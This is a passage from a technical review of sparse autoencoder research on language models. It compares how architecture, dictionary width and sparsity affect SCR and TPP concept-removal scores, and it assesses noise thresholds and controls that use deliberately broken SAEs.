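
Chanin and colleagues propose giving each prefix's reconstruction error its own weight:

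$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_j w_j\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_j\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$ is the reconstruction from prefix $j$. More weight on the small prefixes discourages absorption, and less weight on them discourages hedging. Tuning the weights gave latents that matched single concepts more closely, although neither problem went away. Anyone who wants to claim an SCR gain for a variant like this should train it with several seeds. For the four Matryoshka variants in Chanin's audit, the training seed alone could explain the differences in SCR at N = 20.

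### Where the lead disappears

When L0 exceeds 200, Matryoshka is often no better than the other architectures. This fits the explanation above, since SAEs with more active latents have less feature absorption whatever their architecture, which leaves less for the nested loss to correct.

The lead also depends on width. In the post announcing the 2025 results, Karvonen and colleagues say it is clearest at 65k and may be smaller or absent in narrower SAEs. But their paper describes similar trends at smaller widths, with clearer differences at 65k. A weaker lead in narrow SAEs would again make sense, because absorption is milder there and hedging is worse.

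Matryoshka's advantage on SCR doesn't appear on Pythia-160M, even though the suite includes the same architectures, widths and target L0 values for this model. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the model's abilities. Their tests assume that the model robustly represents concepts such as professions and demographics, which a small model may not do. They therefore base their main comparisons on Gemma-2-2B.

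Results from the even smaller Pythia-70M only partly support this explanation. In the SHIFT experiments on that model, an oracle probe accurately distinguished professors from nurses, and a TopK SAE did better than standard ones, so the test can detect differences between some SAEs even on a very small model. The explanation is more convincing for the four Amazon pairs, because probes on Pythia-70M identified product categories poorly.

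Relative width doesn't explain the result either. A 65k SAE has 85 latents per dimension of Pythia-160M's activation vector, compared with 28 for Gemma-2-2B. If extra latents alone caused splitting and absorption, both problems should have hurt the other architectures more on Pythia, and Matryoshka's lead should have been larger there.

A modified version of the team's explanation fits better. Pythia-160M may represent "nurse" well enough but lack many of the more specific concepts that could absorb it, such as particular kinds of nursing. An ordinary SAE would then keep the general latent intact without a nested loss. Feature absorption results also follow a different pattern on Pythia-160M, as expected if this explanation is right.

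Another possibility is that the test removes a different concept on each model. If the biased probes on Pythia-160M rely mostly on gender, as those on Pythia-70M did, a high score there depends on removing gender. A few latents for words like "she" and "he" may capture gender in any architecture. Profession, the main signal for the Gemma-2-2B probes, covers a wider range of vocabulary, which leaves more room for the nested loss to help. Comparing the architectures pair by pair, with the biased probe's accuracy on each label, would help decide between these explanations.

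So far, the evidence for Matryoshka's lead comes from one layer of one model. Karvonen and colleagues also evaluated SAEs for the larger Gemma-2-9B, but these all came from Gemma Scope and used the JumpReLU architecture, so we can't tell from them whether the architectures rank the same way on that model.

### Whitening the activations

Three other papers changed how SAEs train while keeping an existing activation rule. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* changes the SAE's input. Some directions in activation space vary far more than others, and many vary together. Whitening rotates the activations onto uncorrelated directions and rescales each to a variance of 1:

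$$\mathbf{z} = D^{-1/2}E^\top(\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average activation, the columns of $E$ are the uncorrelated directions, and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds their variances. The SAE encodes and reconstructs $\mathbf{z}$, and the inverse transformation turns the reconstruction back into an ordinary activation vector.

The ReLU and TopK averages given earlier are the paper's baselines without whitening. With whitening, the scores at N = 20 were:

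| Architecture and score | Whitened | Change | p-value | Threshold for two single runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, SCR | 0.271 | +0.095 | < 0.001 | 0.031 |
| ReLU, TPP | 0.098 | +0.078 | < 0.001 | 0.063 |
| TopK, SCR | 0.304 | −0.008 | 0.23 | 0.031 |
| TopK, TPP | 0.152 | +0.011 | 0.24 | 0.063 |

Both ReLU gains exceed the thresholds, but neither TopK change does. The paper reports a 372% ReLU gain on TPP, which is so large mainly because the baseline was only 0.021. Even with whitening, ReLU SAEs scored below unwhitened TopK SAEs on both tests.

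The ReLU gains may come partly from a change in sparsity. The ReLU SAEs were trained with the same three penalty strengths with and without whitening, but whitening changes the scale of the SAE's input, so the same penalty can produce a different L0. A higher L0 would raise TPP by itself. The gain disappeared for TopK SAEs, which have a fixed L0. The paper's explanation is that ReLU SAEs can spread a concept over latents of varying strength and so benefit more from whitening. Comparing ReLU SAEs with the same measured L0 would distinguish between these explanations.

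The ReLU baseline may also have been weak, with more room to improve than SAEBench's, because the paper's learning rate was 0.00005, a sixth of SAEBench's. The paper also makes fewer comparisons than its count suggests. It lists 24 ReLU and 16 TopK configurations, each trained with and without whitening. But two models, two widths and three penalties give 12 ReLU pairs, and using two target L0 values instead of the penalties gives eight TopK pairs, so the larger totals appear to count both SAEs in each pair.

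### Training on the model's predictions

SAEs normally train only to reconstruct the activation vector, although researchers also judge them by how well the language model predicts text from the reconstruction. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, added this goal for a short final stage of training. The loss was

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\Big)$$

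KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's next-token predictions change when $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ replaces $\mathbf{x}$. Karvonen reset $\alpha$ on every batch to keep the two terms equal in size. Using the SAE raises prediction loss, and the extra stage cut that increase by 20–50%.

Its effect on SCR and TPP depended on the architecture and on the SAE's earlier training. Each row below compares SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with similar ones trained only on reconstruction error:

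| Training | SCR and TPP |
|---|---|
| SAEBench ReLU SAEs, fine-tuned for 15 million tokens | Lower |
| SAEBench TopK SAEs, fine-tuned for 15 million tokens | Somewhat higher |
| New TopK SAEs, with the KL term for the last 25 million of 500 million tokens | Slightly lower |
| New TopK SAEs, with the KL term throughout | Much lower |

Karvonen shows the sizes of these changes only in charts, so there are no printed values to compare with the noise thresholds. The TopK gain is also doubtful because a similar final stage lowered the scores of the new TopK SAEs. The gain looked larger when Karvonen took each SAE's best score over several values of N, but picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result. The decline for ReLU SAEs is more consistent, since it appeared both at N = 20 and at the best N.

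One suspected cause is the order of the training data. Normal SAE training shuffles activations from many texts, but the KL term needs whole sequences, so each batch contains many related tokens. Karvonen tested this explanation by raising the batch size from 2 sequences to 32 and found only minor differences on SAEBench. This is evidence against it, although even the larger batch contained long runs of consecutive tokens.

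The extra stage lowered SCR for the ReLU autoencoders. If shrinkage were the main reason for their low scores, as suggested earlier, and the stage partly restored the shrunken activations, SCR should have risen. Either the stage did not reduce shrinkage, or something else accounts for much of the ReLU deficit.

### Aligning the encoder with the decoder

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, constrained the relation between each latent's encoder and decoder. Let $\mathbf{e}_i$ be latent $i$'s row of encoder weights. If an activation is exactly $s\,\mathbf{d}_i$ and there are no bias terms, the latent's activation value is $s\,(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)$. Its reconstruction is correct only if

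$$\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_i = 1$$

Ordinary training doesn't enforce this. Brzozowski and Chung found many latents with a product near zero, and these tended to be harder to interpret. Their method learns a free vector $\mathbf{a}_i$ and builds the encoder row from it:

$$\mathbf{e}_i = \mathbf{a}_i + \frac{1 - \mathbf{a}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_i}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|^2}\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Taking the product of both sides with $\mathbf{d}_i$ shows that it always equals 1.

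At 65k latents on Pythia-160M, aligned SAEs scored higher on SCR than standard ones at every sparsity level. On Gemma-2-2B, standard training was slightly better up to an L0 of about 110. Above that, aligned training was better, and the gap widened as L0 rose. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that alignment helps more when the SAE has to be selective about which latents it activates, but on Gemma it helped more at higher L0, where the SAE is less selective.

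The paper presents these scores as a chart, so readers can't check the gains precisely against the SCR threshold of 0.031. The marginal advantage of standard training at low L0 could easily be noise. The Pythia result is more consistent, but it is also weak evidence if it comes from one run at each of the paper's four penalty strengths. Assuming independent results, one of two equally good methods would beat the other at all four strengths 12.5% of the time.

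Dead latents could explain part of the gain. In the paper's main experiments, which used 50 million training tokens, about 20% of the latents in standard 4k ReLU SAEs were dead, and alignment reduced that to nearly zero. The 2025 SAEBench suite would be a stronger baseline for SCR, because its SAEs were trained on ten times as many tokens and initialised to avoid dead latents.

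## Comparing dictionary widths

The architectures differ most at 65k latents, partly because width affects them differently. In SAEBench, SCR scores fell for most architectures as width grew from 4k to 16k to 65k with N held fixed, but generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs.

### Better reconstruction, worse removal

Karvonen and colleagues averaged each architecture's scores over SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with L0 between 40 and 200. Loss recovered generally rose with width for every architecture, as did the automated interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can predict where a latent fires from a written description of it. Feature absorption got worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Wider SAEs therefore reconstruct better and have latents that are easier to describe, but in most architectures their top 20 latents capture less of a spurious concept.

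Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, report the same contrast after averaging over L0 values of 40, 80 and 160. As width increased, Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost every measure, while other architectures often got worse. They used SAEBench's own SAEs as baselines and trained the Matryoshka SAEs on the same text in the same order, so this isn't independent confirmation.

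Karvonen and colleagues extended the range of widths with Gemma Scope SAEs of 16k, 65k, 131k and 1M latents, evaluated at three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. On both models, SCR and TPP scores fell as width increased, while the loss-recovered score improved. The decline therefore also occurs outside the SAEBench training recipe and on the larger model. These SAEs all use JumpReLU, however, so the results don't show whether a Matryoshka SAE would keep improving beyond 65k latents.

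Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, also ran TPP on another model, GPT-2, using SAEs of many widths and ablating up to 50 latents. Scores generally fell as width increased, with some reversals. Their printed formula has the same reversed sign as SAEBench's, but they used an early version of the SAEBench team's code, so the trend most likely means that wider SAEs did worse.

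SAEBench is inconsistent about whether ReLU improves with width. Karvonen and colleagues write that only Matryoshka improves on disentanglement as width grows, but according to the caption to their chart of SCR changes from 16k to 65k, ReLU improved too. Both could be true if ReLU gained on SCR and lost on the other disentanglement measures. But they also write that non-hierarchical architectures lose SCR across ablation budgets, which the caption contradicts.

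A gain for the ReLU SAEs would not be a reason to choose them, since they had the lowest SCR scores at 65k. But it would complicate the explanation of the decline. The ReLU SAEs also had the most feature absorption in the suite, so they should have lost the most if absorption were the only cause.

### Eight latents or 32

Karvonen and colleagues consider two explanations for the decline. Splitting and absorption may spread a concept over more latents as the SAE widens. A fixed N is also a smaller share of a larger SAE's latents, so ten latents are 0.06% of a 16k SAE but 0.015% of a 65k one.

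As a toy case, suppose the label to remove is gender, which a small SAE represents with 8 latents and a large one with 32. Within each SAE, each gender latent fires on a separate, equal share of the texts, and all of them rank highest by attribution. Ablating a gender latent corrects the biased probe on that latent's texts, so the SCR score equals the fraction of gender latents ablated.

In a third SAE, 8 of the 32 latents might also carry profession. For example, a latent for "midwife" might have absorbed the general "woman" latent. Ablating it would remove both gender and profession from the texts where it fires, so the probe would do no better on them.

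| | Gender in 8 latents | Gender in 32 latents | 32 latents, 8 of them mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR at N = 10 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.23 on average |
| SCR at N = 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Ablating a smaller share of the latents does no harm by itself. If the large SAE also represented gender with 8 latents, ten ablations would remove all of it, however many other latents the SAE had. A fixed N is a handicap only when feature splitting spreads the concept over more latents as width grows. The two explanations therefore overlap, and a useful test is whether a larger N recovers the loss. If it does, the concept is merely spread out. If the wide SAE still performs worse at its best N, some of its latents probably mix concepts.

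Good evidence suggests that widening an SAE changes how it represents old concepts as well as adding new ones. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of different widths. They classed a latent in the larger SAE as novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.7 with every latent in the smaller one, and as a reconstruction latent otherwise. Adding novel latents to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction. Replacing the smaller SAE's latents with the corresponding reconstruction latents generally made reconstruction worse but almost always lowered L0, so the larger SAE represented much of the same content more sparsely. According to Bussmann and colleagues' account of this work, only about a third of the larger SAE's latents are novel when the width doubles.

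Bussmann and colleagues also measured splitting and absorption at 65k latents and an L0 of 40, using the first letter of a word as the concept. The test counts another latent for a letter when adding it to a small probe clearly improves the probe's accuracy.

| 65k SAE, L0 = 40 | Latents per first letter | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 3 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 1 | 0.05 |

Three latents fit easily within a limit of 20, so splitting on this scale would hardly lower SCR. Absorption looks more damaging because much of the information about the first letter sits in latents for particular words, and there may be far more of those than any reasonable N. However, a profession may split into many more latents than a first letter does.

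The smallest prefix of the Matryoshka SAE, here 2,048 latents, effectively works as a narrow SAE regardless of the dictionary's total width. Widening the dictionary therefore does not necessarily split the general latents in that prefix.

### Two Gemma Scope SAEs at seven budgets

Chanin's audit includes five evaluation runs on each of two Gemma Scope SAEs from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with widths of 16k and 65k. The table shows each SAE's average scores. "Needed" is the smallest difference between two five-run averages that is reliable at the 95% level, calculated from the two SAEs' standard deviations.

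| N | SCR, 16k | SCR, 65k | Change | Needed | TPP, 16k | TPP, 65k | Change | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.048 | −0.084 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.005 | −0.004 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.215 | 0.114 | −0.101 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.010 | −0.012 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.287 | 0.174 | −0.113 | 0.012 | 0.037 | 0.025 | −0.012 | 0.019 |
| 20 | 0.363 | 0.263 | −0.100 | 0.014 | 0.069 | 0.045 | −0.024 | 0.027 |
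| 50 | 0.410 | 0.349 | −0.061 | 0.028 | 0.138 | 0.094 | −0.044 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.347 | 0.364 | +0.017 | 0.027 | 0.220 | 0.157 | −0.063 | 0.034 |
| 500 | 0.302 | 0.351 | +0.049 | 0.044 | 0.400 | 0.345 | −0.055 | 0.012 |

On SCR, the 65k SAE scores far below the 16k SAE up to N = 20, with a gap of about nine times the noise threshold at N = 10. The gap shrinks at N = 50 and is within the noise at N = 100. At N = 500 the 65k SAE leads by barely more than the threshold, and using the SAEBench team's published score for the 16k SAE at that budget (0.344) would nearly erase the lead.

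The reversal at large budgets occurs because the 16k SAE peaks at N = 50 and then declines, presumably since the useful latents have run out and changing more damages the intended label. Five hundred latents are 3% of the 16k SAE but 0.8% of the 65k one, so at that budget the wider SAE is damaged less because a smaller share of its latents is changed.

The share of latents ablated does not alone determine the score. The 65k SAE has four times as many latents as the 16k SAE, so ablating 20 of them removes the same share as ablating 5 in the 16k SAE, yet the 65k SAE scores higher (0.263 against 0.215). By logarithmic interpolation between budgets, the 65k SAE needs about 26 ablated latents to match the 16k SAE's score at N = 10. That is 2.6 times the budget for four times the width, as if the concept were split across two or three times as many latents.

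Extra budget narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The best score is 0.364 for the 65k SAE and 0.410 for the 16k SAE. The difference of 0.046 is larger than the noise and about 40% of the gap at N = 10. For this pair, spreading over more latents seems to account for a little over half of the SCR loss, and poorer isolation could account for the rest. This split is tentative because the 65k SAE might peak between N = 100 and N = 500, where Chanin has no measurements.

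On TPP, by contrast, the 65k SAE scores lower at all seven budgets, although the gaps at N = 10 and N = 20 are within the noise. From N = 5 to N = 100, it needs roughly 1.5 to 1.7 times as many latents to match the 16k SAE. Splitting alone would produce a steady ratio like this. Neither SAE's score has peaked by N = 500, so the table can't show whether the 65k SAE would match the 16k SAE at larger budgets.

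A difference in sparsity could explain some of this. Chanin gives an L0 of 124.7 for the 16k SAE but no L0 for the 65k one, so their sparsity may differ. A sparser 65k SAE would probably score lower on TPP for that reason alone, though the effect on SCR would be smaller. SAEBench's charts plot scores against L0 for each Gemma Scope width and still show both scores falling as width increases, so sparsity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The exact ratios above come from one pair of SAEs, and another pair could give different ones.

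In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from a similar test on their own suite. They compared 16k and 65k SAEs at budgets from 5 to 500 and report that SCR still fell with width for non-hierarchical architectures, which they take as a sign that splitting or absorption leads to poor isolation. Chanin's pair shows the same decline up to N = 50 but not at N = 100. The SAEBench changes appear only in a chart, and at N = 100 a difference between two single runs means little unless it is about 0.06 or more, so a small decline there would be weak evidence.

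Their earlier results fit the Gemma Scope pair better. In the December 2024 release, narrower TopK SAEs were clearly better on SCR at a small fixed budget and low L0. When the researchers instead took each SAE's best score over N = 10, 50, 100 and 500, they saw no clear advantage for wider SAEs. Together, these comparisons strongly support the claim that a wide SAE without a nested loss does worse when the experimenter can ablate only 10 or 20 latents. It is less certain whether such an SAE also isolates concepts worse at its best budget.

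### Would longer training rescue the wide SAEs?

SAEBench trained SAEs of every width on the same number of tokens, so each latent in a wide SAE had less training, which could explain the lower scores.

The Gemma Scope results count against this, because Google DeepMind trained those SAEs for much longer and their scores still fell with width. Chanin's training runs suggest that more tokens might even lower scores. In his two 32k BatchTopK SAEs, SCR at N = 20 fell by 0.065 and 0.070 per billion tokens after the first 100 million. The score of a Matryoshka SAE with $k = 50$ barely changed, rising by 0.008 per billion tokens.

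Absorption may be the link, since Karvonen and colleagues found that it increases with training time. If so, training all SAEs on the same number of tokens makes the wide ones look better than they should, and training them to the same stage as the narrow ones would widen the gap. The direction of this effect isn't settled, though, because SAEBench's checkpoints of 16k SAEs showed many measures still improving slowly up to 500 million tokens, and Chanin had only one training run per SAE.

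### Choosing a width

The choice of width depends mainly on how many latents the reader will ablate. Someone who wants to remove a concept by inspecting and ablating 10 or 20 latents by hand should start with a 4k or 16k SAE, unless a Matryoshka SAE is available. At N = 20, the 65k Gemma Scope SAE's SCR score was more than a quarter lower than the 16k SAE's, and the wider SAE had no compensating advantage on this task.

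Width matters much less if software picks the latents and the budget N can vary. Testing several values of N for each SAE on held-out texts is then worthwhile, because the best N differs between widths. Using the 16k SAE's best budget of 50 for both SAEs would slightly understate the wider one's performance.

A reader who needs a wide SAE for other reasons, such as better reconstruction or more specific latents, has good reason to choose a Matryoshka SAE. Karvonen and colleagues suggest a large Matryoshka SAE with an L0 between 50 and 150 as a reasonable choice across many tasks. However, the nested loss with five prefixes lengthened training by about 50% in Bussmann and colleagues' experiments. The evidence for Matryoshka's gains with width comes from Gemma-2-2B, and SCR and TPP follow different patterns on Pythia-160M.

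Width hardly matters when SAE latents are used to detect a concept rather than remove it. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on small sets of latents from Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Averaged over datasets, sparsities and numbers of latents, narrower SAEs did only very slightly better. At the same layer, SCR and TPP fall as width increases. This difference makes sense because a probe can work well with a few latents that fire reliably, whereas ablation requires finding nearly all the latents that carry the concept.

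The effect of dictionary width can depend on the layer, even for detection. In the December 2024 results, wider SAEs were strictly worse at sparse probing in layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, but results at later layers were mixed. Anyone choosing between published SAEs should therefore compare widths at the layer they plan to use.

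## Comparing levels of sparsity

For SAEs of a given width, SCR tends to be highest at moderate L0. TPP keeps rising with L0 and is highest above 400, well beyond the 20 to 200 that researchers normally use.

### Where each score is highest

Karvonen and colleagues (2024) plotted SCR against L0 for SAEs on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, ablating up to 50 latents. For both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, the score had a single peak at an L0 between 20 and 100. They treated such a peak as a sanity check on SCR because earlier work had found the most interpretable latents at similar L0 values. The peak therefore isn't independent evidence that this range is best.

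The language-model filter may also have sharpened the peak. Claude judged most of the selected latents interpretable when L0 was between 20 and 100, so the filter probably removed more latents outside that range. But other ways of selecting latents gave similar results, and SCR scores were still highest at moderate L0 in SAEBench, which has no filter.

The best L0 for TPP was already clearly different in 2024, and the researchers did not determine why. SAEBench then covered L0 values from 20 to 1,000, and Karvonen and colleagues unexpectedly found that values above 400 tended to score better. The same pattern was weaker on RAVEL, which tests edits to facts about cities and people.

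Both papers chart these scores without printing them, but the averages in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* limit how sharp the SCR peak can be. Its eight unwhitened TopK SAEs, four with an L0 of 80 and four with 160, averaged 0.311 with a standard error of 0.008. Even if L0 caused all of the spread, the averages at the two L0 values could differ by at most

$$2 \times 0.008 \times \sqrt{8-1} \approx 0.04$$

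Doubling L0 from 80 to 160 therefore changed the average SCR score by no more than about 14%. The ReLU scores varied more, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 compared with 0.02 for TopK, possibly because the ReLU SAEs' three penalty strengths covered a wider range of L0. For TPP, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 0.2 on the difference, which is too loose to be useful.

### Too few active latents

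Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a very sparse SAE has to combine several concepts in each active latent, which would make the concepts harder to separate. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested this idea on artificial data with five known concepts. On average, two were active at a time, and one was correlated with each of the other four.

An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five concepts. The researchers then started another SAE at the correct solution, but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the other four latents each gained a component of the correlated concept. When the correlation was negative, that component was negative. By the same logic, a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative component of the Harry Potter concept.

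A simplified example shows how this could lower SCR. Suppose every token about a person carries a profession and a gender, but the SAE can activate only one latent, which goes to the profession. Let $\mathbf{n}$ be the direction for "nurse", $\mathbf{g}$ the direction for "woman", $r$ the share of nurses who are women, and $p$ the share of women overall. If the SAE's bias term contains $p\,\mathbf{g}$, the nurse latent with the lowest reconstruction error has the direction

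$$\mathbf{d}_{\text{nurse}} = \mathbf{n} + (r - p)\,\mathbf{g}$$

Say that women make up 90% of nurses, 30% of professors and half of all people in the training text. The nurse latent then includes $+0.4\,\mathbf{g}$ and the professor latent $-0.2\,\mathbf{g}$. Ablating both to remove profession also changes the gender signal:

| Text about | Gender signal before | Gender signal after |
|---|---|---|
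| Female nurse | 1 | 0.6 |
| Male nurse | 0 | −0.4 |
| Female professor | 1 | 1.2 |
| Male professor | 0 | 0.2 |

The ablation narrows the gap between the lowest woman and the highest man from 1 to 0.4, whereas ablating clean latents would have left it at 1. A probe that should now classify by gender therefore makes mistakes more easily.

This is the same kind of mixing as feature hedging, except that the SAE has too few active latents rather than too few latents in total. Chanin and colleagues measured hedging at L0 values from about 5 to 200 and found somewhat more of it in BatchTopK SAEs at very low L0, but width had a much larger effect. Their measure may miss mixing caused by a low L0, because the 64 latents they add don't let the SAE activate more latents at once if $k$ stays the same.

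Poor scores at low L0 can also come from faulty training. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, Matryoshka SAEs with L0 values from 15 to 45 performed worse at the low end, apparently because of dead latents rather than a limit of the architecture. Adding a loss term for each prefix reduced the number of dead latents but did not eliminate them. The benchmark measures how well an SAE recovers known concepts, not SCR, but the share of dead latents is easy to check before attributing poor scores to sparsity.

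### Too many active latents

SCR does not keep rising with L0 as TPP does, so mixing at low L0 cannot be the whole explanation. Something about dense SAEs must also hurt SCR more than TPP.

An SAE's sparsity affects how many texts an ablation changes. In a 65k SAE with an L0 of 40, the average latent fires on 0.06% of tokens. If its firings were independent, it would fire at least once in 7.5% of 128-token texts. With an L0 of 640, that rises to 72%. But each active latent contributes less, because the SAE divides the activation among 16 times as many active latents. Ablating 20 latents in the denser SAE therefore tends to make smaller changes to more texts, including texts where the targeted concept is absent.

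Such side effects may matter more in SCR. Consider two SAEs, with invented numbers for what the top 20 latents remove from a text:

| | Sparse SAE | Dense SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted concept removed | 35% | 45% |
| Other concept removed | 0% | 20% |
| TPP: targeted probe fails | No | Yes |
| TPP: other probe fails | No | No |
| SCR: biased probe corrected | Yes | No |

If we assume that a probe fails once it has lost more than 40% of its concept, the dense SAE scores higher on TPP because it pushes the targeted probe past that threshold and leaves the other probe well short of it.

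For SCR, suppose profession is the label to remove, and a text's profession and gender push the biased probe in opposite directions with strengths of 1.5 and 1. The sparse SAE reduces profession's strength to $1.5 \times 0.65 = 0.975$, just below gender's strength of 1, so the probe now classifies by gender. The dense SAE reduces profession's strength further, to 0.825, but also reduces gender's to 0.8, so profession still outweighs gender and the probe's answer stays wrong.

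This explanation is plausible but at best partial, because SCR and TPP also disagree when L0 is fixed. Chanin and colleagues trained 32k Matryoshka SAEs with $k = 40$, using ten seeds for each of several weightings of the nested loss. TPP was best when each prefix had about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. SCR rose with more weight on the small prefixes, even though that weight increases hedging, which should mix gender into the profession latents and lower SCR. The researchers say they do not fully understand the discrepancy.

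### The untrained SAE with 9,000 active latents

The clearest example of the risk in comparing SAEs of different density is the untrained ReLU SAE that did relatively well on TPP in 2024, without the language-model filter. Karvonen and colleagues attributed its score to its dense activations. Its L0 is about 9,000, nearly four times the number of entries in Gemma-2-2B's activation vector. That is about half of the SAE's 18,432 latents, as expected with random weights, because a random encoder value is positive about half the time.

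The attribution formula helps explain how an SAE that has learned nothing can score. Let $G$ be the difference between a probe's average output on texts of its class and on other texts. Since the probe is linear, ablating a set $A$ of latents changes this difference by exactly

$$\Delta G = -\sum_{i \in A} I_i$$

TPP selects the latents with the largest positive $I_i$, so ablating them always brings the two averages closer together on the texts used for ranking. This happens even if the latents don't represent the class. It also happens if the SAE reconstructs the activation poorly, because the experimenter adds the reconstruction error back.

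Removing the spurious correlation only requires some latents that happen to point along the probe's direction and fire more on the right texts. Among 18,432 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the 50 best aligned with a given probe have an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.06 with it. That is small, but the effects of ablating the latents add up, and with half the latents active, most of the 50 contribute on any text.

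A sparse SAE with random weights should gain much less from chance, because few of those 50 latents would be active on any one text.

A higher TPP score from a denser SAE therefore does not by itself show that the SAE separates concepts better. A useful control would be an SAE with random weights and an activation threshold set to give the same L0 as the trained one. If the control's score also rises with L0, only the difference between the trained SAE's score and the control's is evidence of learning.

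The case doesn't prove that TPP's higher scores for SAEs with an L0 above 400 are an artefact. An L0 of 640 is still far from 9,000, and denser SAEs have less feature absorption, which should raise TPP scores. RAVEL scores follow a similar pattern, which is some evidence that the effect is real. But RAVEL leaves out the reconstruction error, so a dense SAE may score higher there only because it reconstructs more accurately.

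### When a change in L0 looks like a better method

Which training method scores higher can depend on the L0 at which they are compared. On Gemma-2-2B, Brzozowski and Chung's aligned training was slightly behind standard training on SCR up to an L0 of about 110 and ahead by a growing margin above that. A test only at an L0 of 50 would therefore show a small loss and miss the improvement at 300.

For a user who can choose L0, the relevant comparison is between each method's best scores. If SCR peaks between 20 and 100 here too, standard training is marginally ahead in the range that matters most. The growing lead of aligned SAEs at higher L0 could then mean only that their scores fall less as they become denser, even if none of them beats the best standard SAE.

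Brzozowski and Chung compare the two methods at matched L0 rather than at equal sparsity penalties, so unequal sparsity doesn't explain the gap. They describe the L0 range up to 110 as "very low sparsity", which can mislead because a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. The L0 values are therefore a safer guide than the word "sparsity" when reading such results.

### The recommended range of 50 to 150

No single L0 suits every use. These are the broad trends in SAEBench:

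| Measure | L0 that tends to suit it |
|---|---|
| Human interpretability | Low |
| SCR and sparse probing | Moderate |
| TPP and RAVEL | Above 400 |
| Reconstruction and feature absorption | High |

Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise. SAEs in this range do not reach the highest TPP and RAVEL scores, and they lose some reconstruction accuracy and some protection against absorption. They may also be somewhat less interpretable than SAEs with an L0 of 20 or 30. The broad trends have exceptions, such as sparse probing with a single latent, where 65k ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 did best.

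The limits of the range are approximate because only one of the suite's six target values, 80, falls inside it, and the nearest others are 40 and 160. For SCR, being slightly off probably matters little, since the TopK average could have changed only slightly between 80 and 160. TPP is a poor guide for choosing L0 because denser SAEs score higher on it even when untrained. It is better to fix L0 for other reasons and then use TPP to compare SAEs at that value.

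Some evidence favours an L0 in the upper part of the range or above it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the L0 of most commonly used SAEs is too low. In a larger artificial dataset, where 11 of 50 concepts were active on average, an SAE with an L0 of 5 mixed concepts in every latent, while one with an L0 of 18 still had many correct latents. Setting L0 too low was also harder to undo than setting it too high. SAEs that started at an L0 of 20 and moved down to 11 during training learned the right concepts, but those that started at 2 and moved up did not fully recover.

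To estimate the right L0 without knowing the true concepts, they measure the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. Mixing the same concept into many latents makes their directions more alike, so the L0 with the lowest similarity should be close to correct. On artificial data, similarity was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B, it was lowest where sparse probing worked best. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that SCR peaks there too.

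*Shaped SAEs* (2026) tested a new design, the MF-SAE, with 16k latents and L0 values of 40, 80, 160 and 320. An L0 of 320 always did best on SAE Probes, a probing test that covers 113 datasets, and was among the best on SAEBench, though not always first. Experimenters interested in both detecting and removing concepts therefore have reason to include 320 in the sweep, even though it is more than twice the recommended maximum.

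## Checking whether the scores track SAE quality

Choosing an architecture, width or L0 by its SCR or TPP score makes sense only if better SAEs score higher. Researchers have checked this by trying the two scores on cases where they know, or think they know, what the result should be. Repeated runs aren't enough, because a score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing.

### Deliberately broken SAEs

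Chanin broke a 16k Gemma Scope SAE in two ways. In one copy he shuffled the decoder directions, so each latent still fired on the same tokens but wrote another latent's direction into the activation. In the other he replaced the weights with random ones and tuned a single activation threshold until L0 was 124.5, close to the original's 124.7. He evaluated each version with three seeds and ran SCR only on the four Bias in Bios pairs.

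| Score | Intact SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 ± 0.025 | −0.002 ± 0.039 | −0.002 ± 0.001 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 ± 0.029 | 0.004 ± 0.008 | 0.002 ± 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 ± 0.004 | 0.290 ± 0.002 | 0.291 ± 0.002 |
| Sparse probing | 0.858 ± 0.004 | 0.857 ± 0.005 | 0.744 ± 0.008 |
| SAE Probes | 0.881 ± 0.000 | 0.881 ± 0.000 | 0.745 ± 0.003 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 ± 0.010 | 0.790 ± 0.005 | 0.694 ± 0.012 |

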